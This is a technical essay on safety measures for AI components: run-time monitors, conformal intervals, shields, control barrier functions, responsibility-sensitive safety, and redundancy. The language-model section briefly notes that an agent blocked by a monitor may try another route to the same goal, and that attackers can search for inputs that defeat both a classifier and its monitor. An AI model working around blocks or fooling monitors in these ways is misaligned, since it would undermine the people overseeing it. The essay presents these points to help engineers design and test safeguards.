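A box monitor checks values that come from the model, so a disturbance that disrupts the model can disrupt the monitor too. Dario and colleagues saw this when they added a box monitor to their runway detector. With the heaviest image noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6 percent of images, and the box monitor caught only about 1 in 17 of those errors. The monitor that checks brightness and similar properties rejected all the noisy images.

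### How certain is the model?

Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The simplest uncertainty monitor treats the largest of these numbers as the model's confidence and raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, warns that classifiers often fail silently, with outputs that are confident and wrong. Li and colleagues tested this score and similar ones on 14 image models. When they set the threshold to pass 95 percent of familiar images, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images also passed on average.

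Calibration makes the score easier to interpret. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed accuracy, so that 80 percent of the outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Engineers can fit a curve from raw score to accuracy on held-back data. They can then measure the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) separates out the part of the Brier score that comes from underestimating the error rate, which is worse for safety than overestimating it.

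Engineers can use a calibrated probability p that the output is right to set the threshold for referring a case to a person. Suppose an error costs C, a referral costs R, and the person always settles the case correctly. Referral costs less on average when (1 − p) × C > R, or p < 1 − R/C. If an error costs ten times as much as a referral, the monitor should refer every case with p below 0.9.

Bomatter and Gouk set their threshold at 0.6 and combined this monitor with their test for unfamiliar recordings, tuned to reject about 1 percent of ordinary ones. They tried these checks on ordinary recordings and on a mixture in which half the recordings had the wrong sampling rate.

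| Recordings rejected | Ordinary: share answered | Ordinary: answers correct | Mixture: share answered | Mixture: answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Uncertain | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Unfamiliar or uncertain | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Low confidence flagged difficult ordinary recordings but gave little protection against the disturbed ones. The test for unfamiliar recordings removed nearly all the disturbed ones but did little to catch errors on ordinary recordings. Even with both monitors, about one answer in six was wrong. Testing on only one type of recording would have made one of the monitors look useless. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) criticises current metrics for mostly scoring the detection of errors on ordinary inputs separately from the detection of unfamiliar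 inputs.

Another sign of uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained separately for the same task. But Li and colleagues point out that training on more data of a familiar kind reduces uncertainty about the models' parameters, so the models disagree less, even about inputs that remain just as unfamiliar.

### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set or interval that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the usual procedure. Engineers choose a score that is larger the worse an answer fits the input, such as the size of the model's error. They compute it for n calibration examples that the model did not train on and sort the results from smallest to largest. For a tolerated error rate α, the threshold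 q is the score at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a new input, the set contains every answer with a score of at most q.

Suppose a model estimates the distance to the nearest worker, and the arm must stop whenever a worker is within 1.40 metres. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 centimetres and the model reports 1.50 metres, the interval runs from 1.38 to 1.62 metres. The monitor raises an alarm because the worker may be too close. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies the same idea to a predicted path. The monitor computes the safety margin for the worst path within the bounds and triggers an override if the margin is negative.

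The guarantee holds for any model, provided that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples. It applies only to the average over all inputs, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that it does not extend to subgroups. If a fifth of the factory's work happens at night, the intervals could contain the true distance 95 percent of the time by day and only 70 percent at night, and still reach 90 percent overall.

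Coverage can rise or fall when conditions change. Coverage that is too low is more dangerous, and *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines catastrophic failures of this kind in a COVID-19 case study. In *Green SARC* (2026), a threshold calibrated on short conversations gave 98.8 percent coverage on long ones instead of the intended 90, so the system rejected work needlessly. An adaptive threshold, which the system keeps adjusting, brought coverage back to 90.0 percent. But the system can only adjust the threshold this way if it learns the right answers soon after its decisions, and the factory seldom finds out whether its detector has overlooked someone.

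### Error rates for known conditions

An uncertainty wrapper estimates the chance of error from outside the model, so it also works for models whose inner workings are inaccessible. It builds on a distinction between three sources of uncertainty. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018) describes these as the limits of the model itself, poor input quality and use outside the intended scope.

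In the wrapper that *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes, a decision tree divides the test cases by conditions that affect input quality, such as rain or darkness, until the error rate is similar throughout each group. A separate part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the system is outside its scope. The wrapper combines the two into an uncertainty estimate, which *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) defines as an upper bound on the chance of error at a chosen confidence level. For example, if a detector was wrong on 10 of 1,000 dark, rainy test images, the observed error rate is 1 percent, but the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is about 1.7 percent.

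Engineers can see why such a monitor raised an alarm because it uses conditions that people can name. However, it gives every image in a group the same estimate, so it cannot pick out the one dark image on which the detector fails. The estimates also become outdated. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a similar division by situation and uses evidence from operation to update the estimate for each one.

### Is the output plausible?

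An output monitor compares the AI component's output with a model of what is possible. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, a motor's rotor turns 36 degrees in a millisecond. If the network's estimate of the rotor's position jumps by 90 degrees in that time, the estimate is wrong, even if the input looks familiar. The monitor can raise an alarm when the reported position differs from the expected one by more than a fixed limit. Scholz and colleagues recommend system-level sanity checks for some of the disturbances that their input monitors handled poorly.

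For cameras, Dario and colleagues list checks on the size, shape and position of detected objects, and on objects that appear and vanish between frames. If there is no simple model of plausible outputs, TR 5469 suggests training a second, simpler network on the main model's outputs and using it with labelled data to predict how far to trust each output.

These monitors catch errors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but they miss errors that look plausible. An estimate that is always 10 degrees too high still changes at the right speed, so it passes the check on the motor. If the people detector never reports a worker who is standing still, the monitor misses the error because the floor appears empty in every frame.

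### What a monitor gains and what it costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures. Safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. If every error is equally serious, engineers can calculate them by counting over n decisions:

- safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n
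- residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n
- availability cost = right outputs rejected / n

The first two add up to the model's original error rate.

Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the errors and falsely flags 1 percent of the right decisions will raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, and miss 10 errors. As shares of all decisions, the safety gain is 0.09 percent, the residual hazard 0.01 percent and the availability cost about 1 percent. Only about one alarm in twelve is real, so a person who spends a minute on each alarm needs about 18 hours to find the 90 errors.

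This is because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 999 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Catching the last 10 errors would hardly change the ratio of real to false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make nearly half of the alarms real. The effect of false alarms also depends on what an alarm triggers, since a brief pause of the arm is far less disruptive than an emergency stop of the whole line.

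Errors were much more common in Dario and colleagues' runway test, where the detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 images from 79 runways. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all the images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
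| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Neuron values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors cut the number of erroneous images that got through by almost half, and Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have lowered the residual hazard to about 12 percent, so most of the gain came from rejecting so many images. Of the images that all three monitors accepted, nearly 18 percent were still wrong. The monitor for image properties was deliberately simple. Dario and colleagues judge the availability too low for safety-critical use, a problem that would have been hidden if they had reported only the safety gain.

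Treating every error as equally serious is a simplification, because overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is usually less dangerous than overlooking one on the road, and a false alarm can itself cause harm. The general definitions therefore compare the expected safety and progress of the whole system with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes how researchers estimate this in simulation by running each scenario once with the monitor and once without.

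### Screening the inputs and outputs of a language model

Companies can monitor a language model with a screening classifier, a second model trained to separate allowed text from forbidden text. An input classifier checks a request before the main model answers it. An output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user or a software tool, so it can also catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request. Each classifier scores the text, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold.

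The main model's own uncertainty would be a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested a language model that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and was right on 96.3 percent of familiar pairs. They set the uncertainty threshold so that 95 percent of familiar pairs passed. More than 95 percent of pairs from a second dataset and more than 92 percent from a third also passed, so flagging pairs at random would have worked about as well.

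Training a monitor on examples of what it should reject works better, but only if later cases resemble the examples. Li and colleagues trained an image model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then correctly classed bottles and cans as "something else", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A screening classifier trained on known attacks can fail in the same way when a new attack looks more like an ordinary request than a known attack.

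Forbidden requests are also rare in many services, so false alarms are again a problem. If one request in 10,000 is forbidden, a classifier that wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the others still raises about ten false alarms for each forbidden request.

Software agents work in many steps, so even a monitor that rarely misses a violation becomes more likely to miss one over a whole session. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives a rule for setting the monitor's threshold to account for this. If a session has H steps and the tolerable chance of an unsafe session is δ, engineers calibrate the threshold on known violations so that the monitor misses at most a fraction δ/H of them. For 50 steps and a tolerable chance of 1 percent, the monitor may miss at most 1 violation in 5,000. Conformal calibration to that level takes about 5,000 example violations, even if the monitor catches all of them.

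The rule assumes that the steps in operation resemble those in the calibration data, but the monitor's own actions can change those steps. When the monitor blocks a command, one agent may stop while another tries a different way to achieve the same goal. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that two agents can look identical in tests where nothing is blocked and still need different amounts of blocking in operation. Engineers therefore have to test an agent with the monitor switched on.

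Attackers also make monitoring harder, because they can keep trying until an input gets through. TR 5469 notes that a hostile input can make a classifier wrong but still confident, so a monitor that checks confidence raises no alarm. If the monitor is also a trained model, an attacker can search for an input that defeats both. Miss rates measured on ordinary traffic are therefore poor evidence of how well a monitor will catch such attacks. Tests in which people attack the model and its monitor together give better evidence.

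## What can rules on the output guarantee?

A run-time monitor estimates whether an AI component is wrong, so some errors get past it. An output rule can give firmer assurance, because an output that breaks the rule can't do harm if the system never acts on it, however badly the component performs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers can also retrain or replace the component without verifying the rule again. The hard part is finding a rule that prevents the harm and still leaves the component useful.

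### From fixed limits to safe envelopes

A driverless cart in the factory might use a trained model to choose how hard to accelerate or brake. The simplest rules are a range limit, such as a top speed, and a rate limit, which restricts how fast a command may change. Clamping replaces a value outside the range with the nearest value inside it. A plausibility check rejects outputs that contradict physics or other data, like the motor position that jumped 90 degrees in a millisecond. These rules are easy to program and test, but they guarantee little about harm, because a cart moving at 1 metre per second can be within its speed limit and still hit someone standing 10 centimetres ahead.

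A fixed limit can prevent the collision if it is strict enough. Suppose the cart can slow by 2 metres per second every second, and a person may be only 25 centimetres away when the cart first detects them. The speed limit can then be at most 1 metre per second, because the cart needs 25 centimetres to stop from that speed. But the same limit applies in an empty hall, where the cart could safely go much faster. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that simple limits like this can cancel the benefit of using AI.

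A better limit depends on the situation. If the way ahead is clear for d metres, the cart can stop in time as long as its speed is at most √(2 × 2 × d) m/s. The limit is therefore 1 m/s when the clear distance is 0.25 m, 2 m/s at 1 m and 4 m/s at 4 m. The set of actions that such a rule permits is called a safe envelope, and TR 5469 recommends making it as wide as safety allows.

Momentum complicates the calculation, because a machine doesn't respond to a command at once. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that doesn't break the rule, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the machine can keep obeying it. A useful output rule has to keep the machine in the safe set.

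The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system of this kind that overrides the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot fainted in a tight turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. To avoid unnecessary interventions, its designers used a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot expected that a single false recovery would make pilots switch the system off.

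### Shields

A shield is an output rule that engineers compute from a model of the system's states and actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes placing the shield either before the AI component, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the component, where it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The rule can also cover a sequence of actions. For example, it can require a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

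The computation resembles a game in which the system chooses actions and the environment responds in the worst possible way. The algorithm first marks all the unsafe states. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. If a car is heading for a cliff, the marked states include those in which it is still on the road but moving too fast to stop, so the shield makes it slow down while it can still stop.

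In many systems every action carries some small risk, and a shield that demanded certainty would block them all. The tool that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* can therefore use probabilities. For an action a in state s, it computes

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′).

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. P is the probability of each, and p(s′) is the chance of later reaching an unsafe state from it, even with the best possible actions from then on. The shield permits the action if the risk is no higher than a threshold. In one example, the threshold is 5 percent over 15 steps.

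Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone is behind a blind corner and that, if someone is there, the cart has a 20 percent chance of hitting them even if it does everything right after driving on. The risk of driving on is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, and the shield permits it. If the chance of hitting them is 60 percent instead, the risk is 6 percent and the shield blocks the action.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so it does not limit the total risk over a shift. A component that takes 20 independent risks of 5 percent each has a 64 percent chance of at least one failure. Engineers should derive the threshold from the tolerable rate of harm and the number of risky decisions.

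The model does not have to be detailed, but Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be conservative, so it must include everything the real environment can do. If the model leaves out the possibility of a person running round the corner, the shield does not protect against that. Pranger and Könighofer consider building the model to be the main work left once their tool is available.

### Control barrier functions

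Many machines move continuously instead of in separate steps. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a method for them that now underlies many safety filters. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x such that the safe set consists of all states with

h(x) ≥ 0.

The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

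dh/dt ≥ −α h(x), with α > 0.

When h is large, the machine is far from danger and h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it.

Often several commands satisfy the condition, and the filter outputs the one closest to the AI component's command, u_AI. To do this, it finds the command u that minimises (u − u_AI)² while meeting the condition and staying within the machine's physical limits. For most machines this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

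For the cart, x consists of the distance d to an obstacle and the speed v. If the cart's strongest braking is b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so a natural choice is

h = d − v²/(2b).

The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, so dh/dt = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

If the cart travels at 2 metres per second, with b = 2 and α = 1, it needs 1 metre to stop, so h = d − 1 and the condition simplifies to u ≤ d − 3. The table shows what the filter does if the model outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

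| Distance (m) | h | Highest permitted u | Command sent to the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 (brake) |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 (full braking) |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 | none is possible |

If the model were already braking at 1.8 when the obstacle was 1.5 metres away, the filter would change nothing. Engineers can also adjust how early the filter intervenes. With α = 4, the cart can keep its speed when the obstacle is 1.5 metres away, but it then has to brake more sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial machines with a single parameter that sets how early it intervenes.

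Barrier functions are also the best answer to the warning about crude limits, because they leave the component's commands unchanged until danger is near and then change them as little as possible. TR 5469 suggests them for machines with momentum, though it notes that the resulting safe sets are usually conservative. Finding a good h can be difficult. It takes one line of algebra for the cart, but for an arm with several joints, Hobbs and colleagues would expect the known methods either to scale poorly or to produce a safe set much smaller than necessary, which would bring back some of the problem with crude limits.

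### A safe distance from the car in front

The cart's obstacle stood still. On a road, safety also depends on what other drivers do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the company Mobileye introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turns the legal duty of care into formulas. For a car that follows another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

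d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car's response time is ρ, and it may accelerate by up to a during that time. After that it brakes by at least b_min, while the front car brakes by at most b_max. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance.

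Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8. The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 metres to stop and the front car needs 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 29 metres. If the gap gets smaller than this, the rear car has to start braking within its response time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car does not brake harder than b_max or drive backwards. The rear car cannot measure b_max, so someone has to choose a value for it. Raising it from 8 to 10 increases the required distance to 34 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the required distance would be 54 metres, which is too long for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. RSS includes similar rules for cutting in, right of way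 and limited visibility.

Even then, RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, and that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules. The car can still be in an accident, because a car with others on all sides can't prevent them from driving into it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) therefore formulates the theory as a set of assumptions and the guarantees that follow from them.

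*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies a gap in the formula. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but they can also collide before then. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 9 metres per second squared, while the front car travels at 20 and brakes at 4. Both need 50 metres to stop, so if the rear car responds instantly, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 10 metres on the front car in the first two seconds, so it will hit the front car if it starts less than 10 metres behind. The original proof avoids this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues added a term for cases where the rear car brakes harder.

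They also questioned whether a car can get accurate values for the formula's inputs. Worn tyres, hot brakes, ice, slopes and curves can all reduce braking, and the car in front may have unusually good brakes. A following distance that is safe on an icy hill would be far longer than necessary on a dry, flat road. They proposed dividing the operational design domain into small regions, each with its own limits, and proving safety within each one. The car can then follow more closely on a dry road, but the proof applies only if the car has correctly identified the region it is in.

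*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Response time matters a great deal for these functions, since an extra tenth of a second adds about 3 metres to the distance in the example.

### Language models: correct form and correct content

The form of a language model's output is the easiest property to guarantee. Programs often need the output in JSON, a text format with named fields. A schema specifies which fields must appear and what type of value each may hold, for example that "quantity" must be a whole number. A schema check rejects any finished output that does not match the schema.

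Constrained decoding prevents outputs that violate the schema. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate program tracks the position in the schema and rules out all tokens that would make the output invalid. The model then chooses among the rest. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes one tool, Outlines, that does this by converting the schema into a finite state machine, a list of positions with the permitted moves from each. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares six such tools on about 10,000 schemas from real use. It also tests which types of constraint each tool supports, because a tool cannot guarantee a constraint that it does not support.

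Output that follows the schema can still have the wrong content. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models convert 300 restaurant orders into a form that a program could execute. Some orders were impossible or dangerous, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. The table shows the results, in percent, with the schema enforced.

| Model | Valid form | Completely correct | Accepted an order it should not have |
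|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 81.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 36.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 2.0 | 41.7 |

These are small or older models, the orders were artificial, and Li's marking was strict enough to count leaving out a standard portion size as an error. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the error rate of a good ordering system today. They do show that output with perfect form can have almost any error rate in its content.

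Larger models show the same gap. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from texts into a given schema. The model with the best overall score, GPT-5.4, produced valid output 99.3 percent of the time, but only 79.8 percent of its values matched the reference answer exactly, and only 46.9 percent of its outputs were right in every field. Exact matching is harsh, since "United States" scores zero if the reference says "American". Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible, so a system that allows reasoning may do better.

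It is less clear whether enforcing the form makes the content worse. Enforcing the schema made no statistically detectable difference to correctness for the two larger models in Li's test, GPT-OSS and Qwen3. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* cites work in which enforcement made models with 7 to 9 billion parameters less accurate on mathematics problems. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the combination of model, prompt, schema and decoding software. Engineers should therefore measure accuracy with the constraint on.

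Rules can also catch some content errors. Li recommends checking each order against the menu and the safety policy, and asking the customer when a check fails instead of repairing the order automatically. Such a check would catch a burger with pineapple, which the menu does not offer. It would not catch the error if a model turned "two vegan bowls, only one with avocado" into two bowls with avocado, because that is also a valid order. It would also fail if the model omitted the peanut allergy. With the schema enforced, the models did not preserve customers' allergies correctly in 4.7 percent of cases.

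### Permission rules for agents

Software agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as one that sends an email or pays a refund. A permission rule checks each call before it runs. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition and a consequence. For example, when the agent starts a payment (trigger) above a set amount (condition), the user has to confirm it (consequence). The software in *Agentao* (2026) allows each call, denies it, or asks a person. It combines rules from several sources and applies some prohibitions before all other rules, so a user's broad permission cannot override them.

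Suppose an agent tries to refund 80 euros. The guard looks up the order in the company's database and allows the call if the customer paid at least that much and has not already had a refund. The check uses only the database, so it does not depend on the agent's account of the situation. A rule applied to each call separately can still miss a harmful sequence. If refunds above 100 euros need approval, an agent could pay out 900 euros in ten refunds of 90 euros. To prevent this, the rule has to limit the total, which requires keeping a history, as a shield does.

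Some conditions are harder to look up, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an attacker's email. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model only to classify such facts and leaves the decision to fixed rules, though a wrong classification can still let a bad call through. It also gives the agent only the minimum permissions for its current task. *Think Before You Act* (2026) summarises CaMeL, a system that separates the trusted instructions controlling the agent from untrusted data.

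*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that permission rules, in the form of short checks on a call's arguments and the state of the database, can raise the share of tasks an agent completes. Without the checks, an agent may break a company policy unnoticed and change the database in a way that makes the task impossible to finish. A blocked call leaves the database unchanged, so the agent can try something else.

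### What the guarantee depends on

All these guarantees have the form "if the assumptions hold, the harm does not occur". Each of the four main assumptions can fail even when the rule itself works perfectly.

The rule has to capture the hazard. The cart's filter protects people in front of it, but the hard braking it commands could throw a heavy load onto someone beside it. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes fixed security rules for agents, stresses that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. It recommends testing rules on scenarios written by other people, and inserting errors into the rules to see whether the tests detect them.

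The measured state must also be correct. If the cart's sensor overstates every distance by 30 centimetres, the filter can let the cart hit a person at up to 1.1 metres per second while still calculating that h ≥ 0. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from each reading, but the cart then stops earlier every time. A wet floor that halves the braking causes the same problem. At 2 metres per second the cart then needs 2 metres to stop instead of 1, so if it starts braking 1 metre from a person, it hits them at about 1.4 metres per second. When the distance comes from a trained detector, the detector's errors can also break the guarantee.

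In the last row of the cart's table, someone steps out of a doorway 80 centimetres ahead and no permitted action exists. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter's optimisation problem can have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with what the motors or brakes can do. For machines with linear equations of motion, they give tests that certify in advance where a solution always exists. Two rules can also conflict, as when an aircraft can avoid the ground only by entering forbidden airspace, so designers have to decide beforehand which rule takes priority. Pranger and Könighofer's shield sensibly falls back on the least risky action, but by then the risk is above the threshold.

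Finally, the check has to finish in time. At 2 metres per second, the cart travels 40 centimetres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, and engineers must add that to the stopping distance. Wabersich and colleagues offer a faster version of their filter that uses a learned approximation, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact calculation. For a software agent, the danger is that something changes between the check and the action. Two refund requests for the same order could both pass before either payment appears in the database. The database can prevent this by treating the check and the payment as one indivisible operation.

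### Outputs that a program can check in full

A machine-checked proof avoids most of these problems. The AI component writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, conventional program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check does not depend on how the component found the proof or how many attempts failed first. The checker does not rely on sensor readings that might be wrong, can reject any proof without causing harm, and can usually take as long as it needs. Engineers have to trust the checker and the axioms, but not the model.

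The guarantee still depends on the theorem stating what people meant. Suppose a company asks a model for a program that sorts a list, together with a proof that the result is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the checker will correctly accept the proof. The theorem must also state that the result contains the same items as the original list. Someone who understands what the program is for must therefore read the theorem and its definitions, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

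The same method can verify a safety filter. A proof can show that the barrier condition keeps h from falling below zero in the cart's equations of motion, but the result applies to the real cart only if its brakes behave as the equations describe. Bloomfield and Rushby consider current proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. For physical machines, I think it's more realistic to prove that the filter's logic is correct and test the brakes, sensors and timing separately.

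## How much does redundancy help when AI components make the same mistakes?

An output rule needs something to check against, such as a stopping distance or a database entry. The factory has nothing like that to confirm whether a camera image contains a person, but it can run several detectors on the image and compare their outputs. This helps less the more often the detectors are wrong about the same image.

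### Forms of redundancy

Repeated computation runs the same model again on the same input. It catches temporary hardware faults, such as a bit flipped by radiation, because the same fault is unlikely to occur in both runs. It doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes consistently. For example, a detector that never learnt to recognise a crouching worker will miss him on every run. A language model's answers can vary between runs because it usually picks its words partly at random, but the runs can still share mistakes that come from its training.

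The separately trained models in an ensemble can differ in architecture or training data. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a whole program from the same specification, producing N independent versions. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists Airbus flight controls, railway signalling and reactor protection among the uses of N-version programming. Diverse sensors respond to different physical properties, so darkness that blinds a camera, for example, does not affect a laser scanner.

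### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three detectors each miss a person with probability p, and the arm stops when at least two of them report someone. The vote fails if exactly two detectors miss the person or if all three do. If the misses are independent, a given pair misses while the third detector succeeds with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three miss with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

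3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If each detector misses 1 person in 100, the vote misses about 1 in 3,400, which is 34 times better. If each detector misses half the people, the vote is no better than one detector, and if each misses more than half, the vote is worse.

Now suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 makes all three detectors miss the person, perhaps because their training data didn't include dark overalls against a dark floor. Each detector still misses 1 person in 100 overall, and the remaining misses are independent. The vote then fails about 1 time in 800, so it is only 8 times better than one detector. Adding more detectors of the same kind could not bring the failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

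Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two components. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both err with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two detectors each miss 1 person in 100, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises the rate of joint misses from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. If two components are each wrong 30 percent of the time, the same correlation raises the rate of joint errors only from 9 to 11 percent. A given correlation therefore increases joint errors by a larger factor when the components are more accurate.

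### Why separately built versions fail together

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained why versions can fail together even if their builders never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly built version fails on input x. Two versions built independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and the average over all inputs is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

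The first term on the right is the rate at which the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the versions fail together more often than that.

Suppose a detector encounters one person in ten in dim light. It misses 1 in 10 of those people and nobody in good light, so it misses 1 in 100 overall. Two such detectors both miss the same person 1 time in 1,000, ten times as often as they would if their misses were independent. A majority vote among three misses about 1 person in 360, which is less than four times better than a single detector.

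Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs hard:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative. If a camera-based detector misses people only in dim light, a laser scanner misses them only in steam, and dim light and steam never occur together, the detectors never miss the same person. Deliberately choosing components that fail under different conditions can therefore make joint failures rarer than they would be if the components failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses the same equation for a model that writes code and another that checks it, and the equation applies equally to any component and its guard.

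Bishop describes a real case of negative correlation between failures. Teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a program for a simple reactor protection system, and researchers later switched individual faults in these programs on and off to see which ones caused failures together. Some pairs of faults never caused the programs to fail together, because one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so at least one of the two programs was always right. Most of the pairs that failed together unusually often came from problems in the shared specification.

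### Two experiments forty years apart

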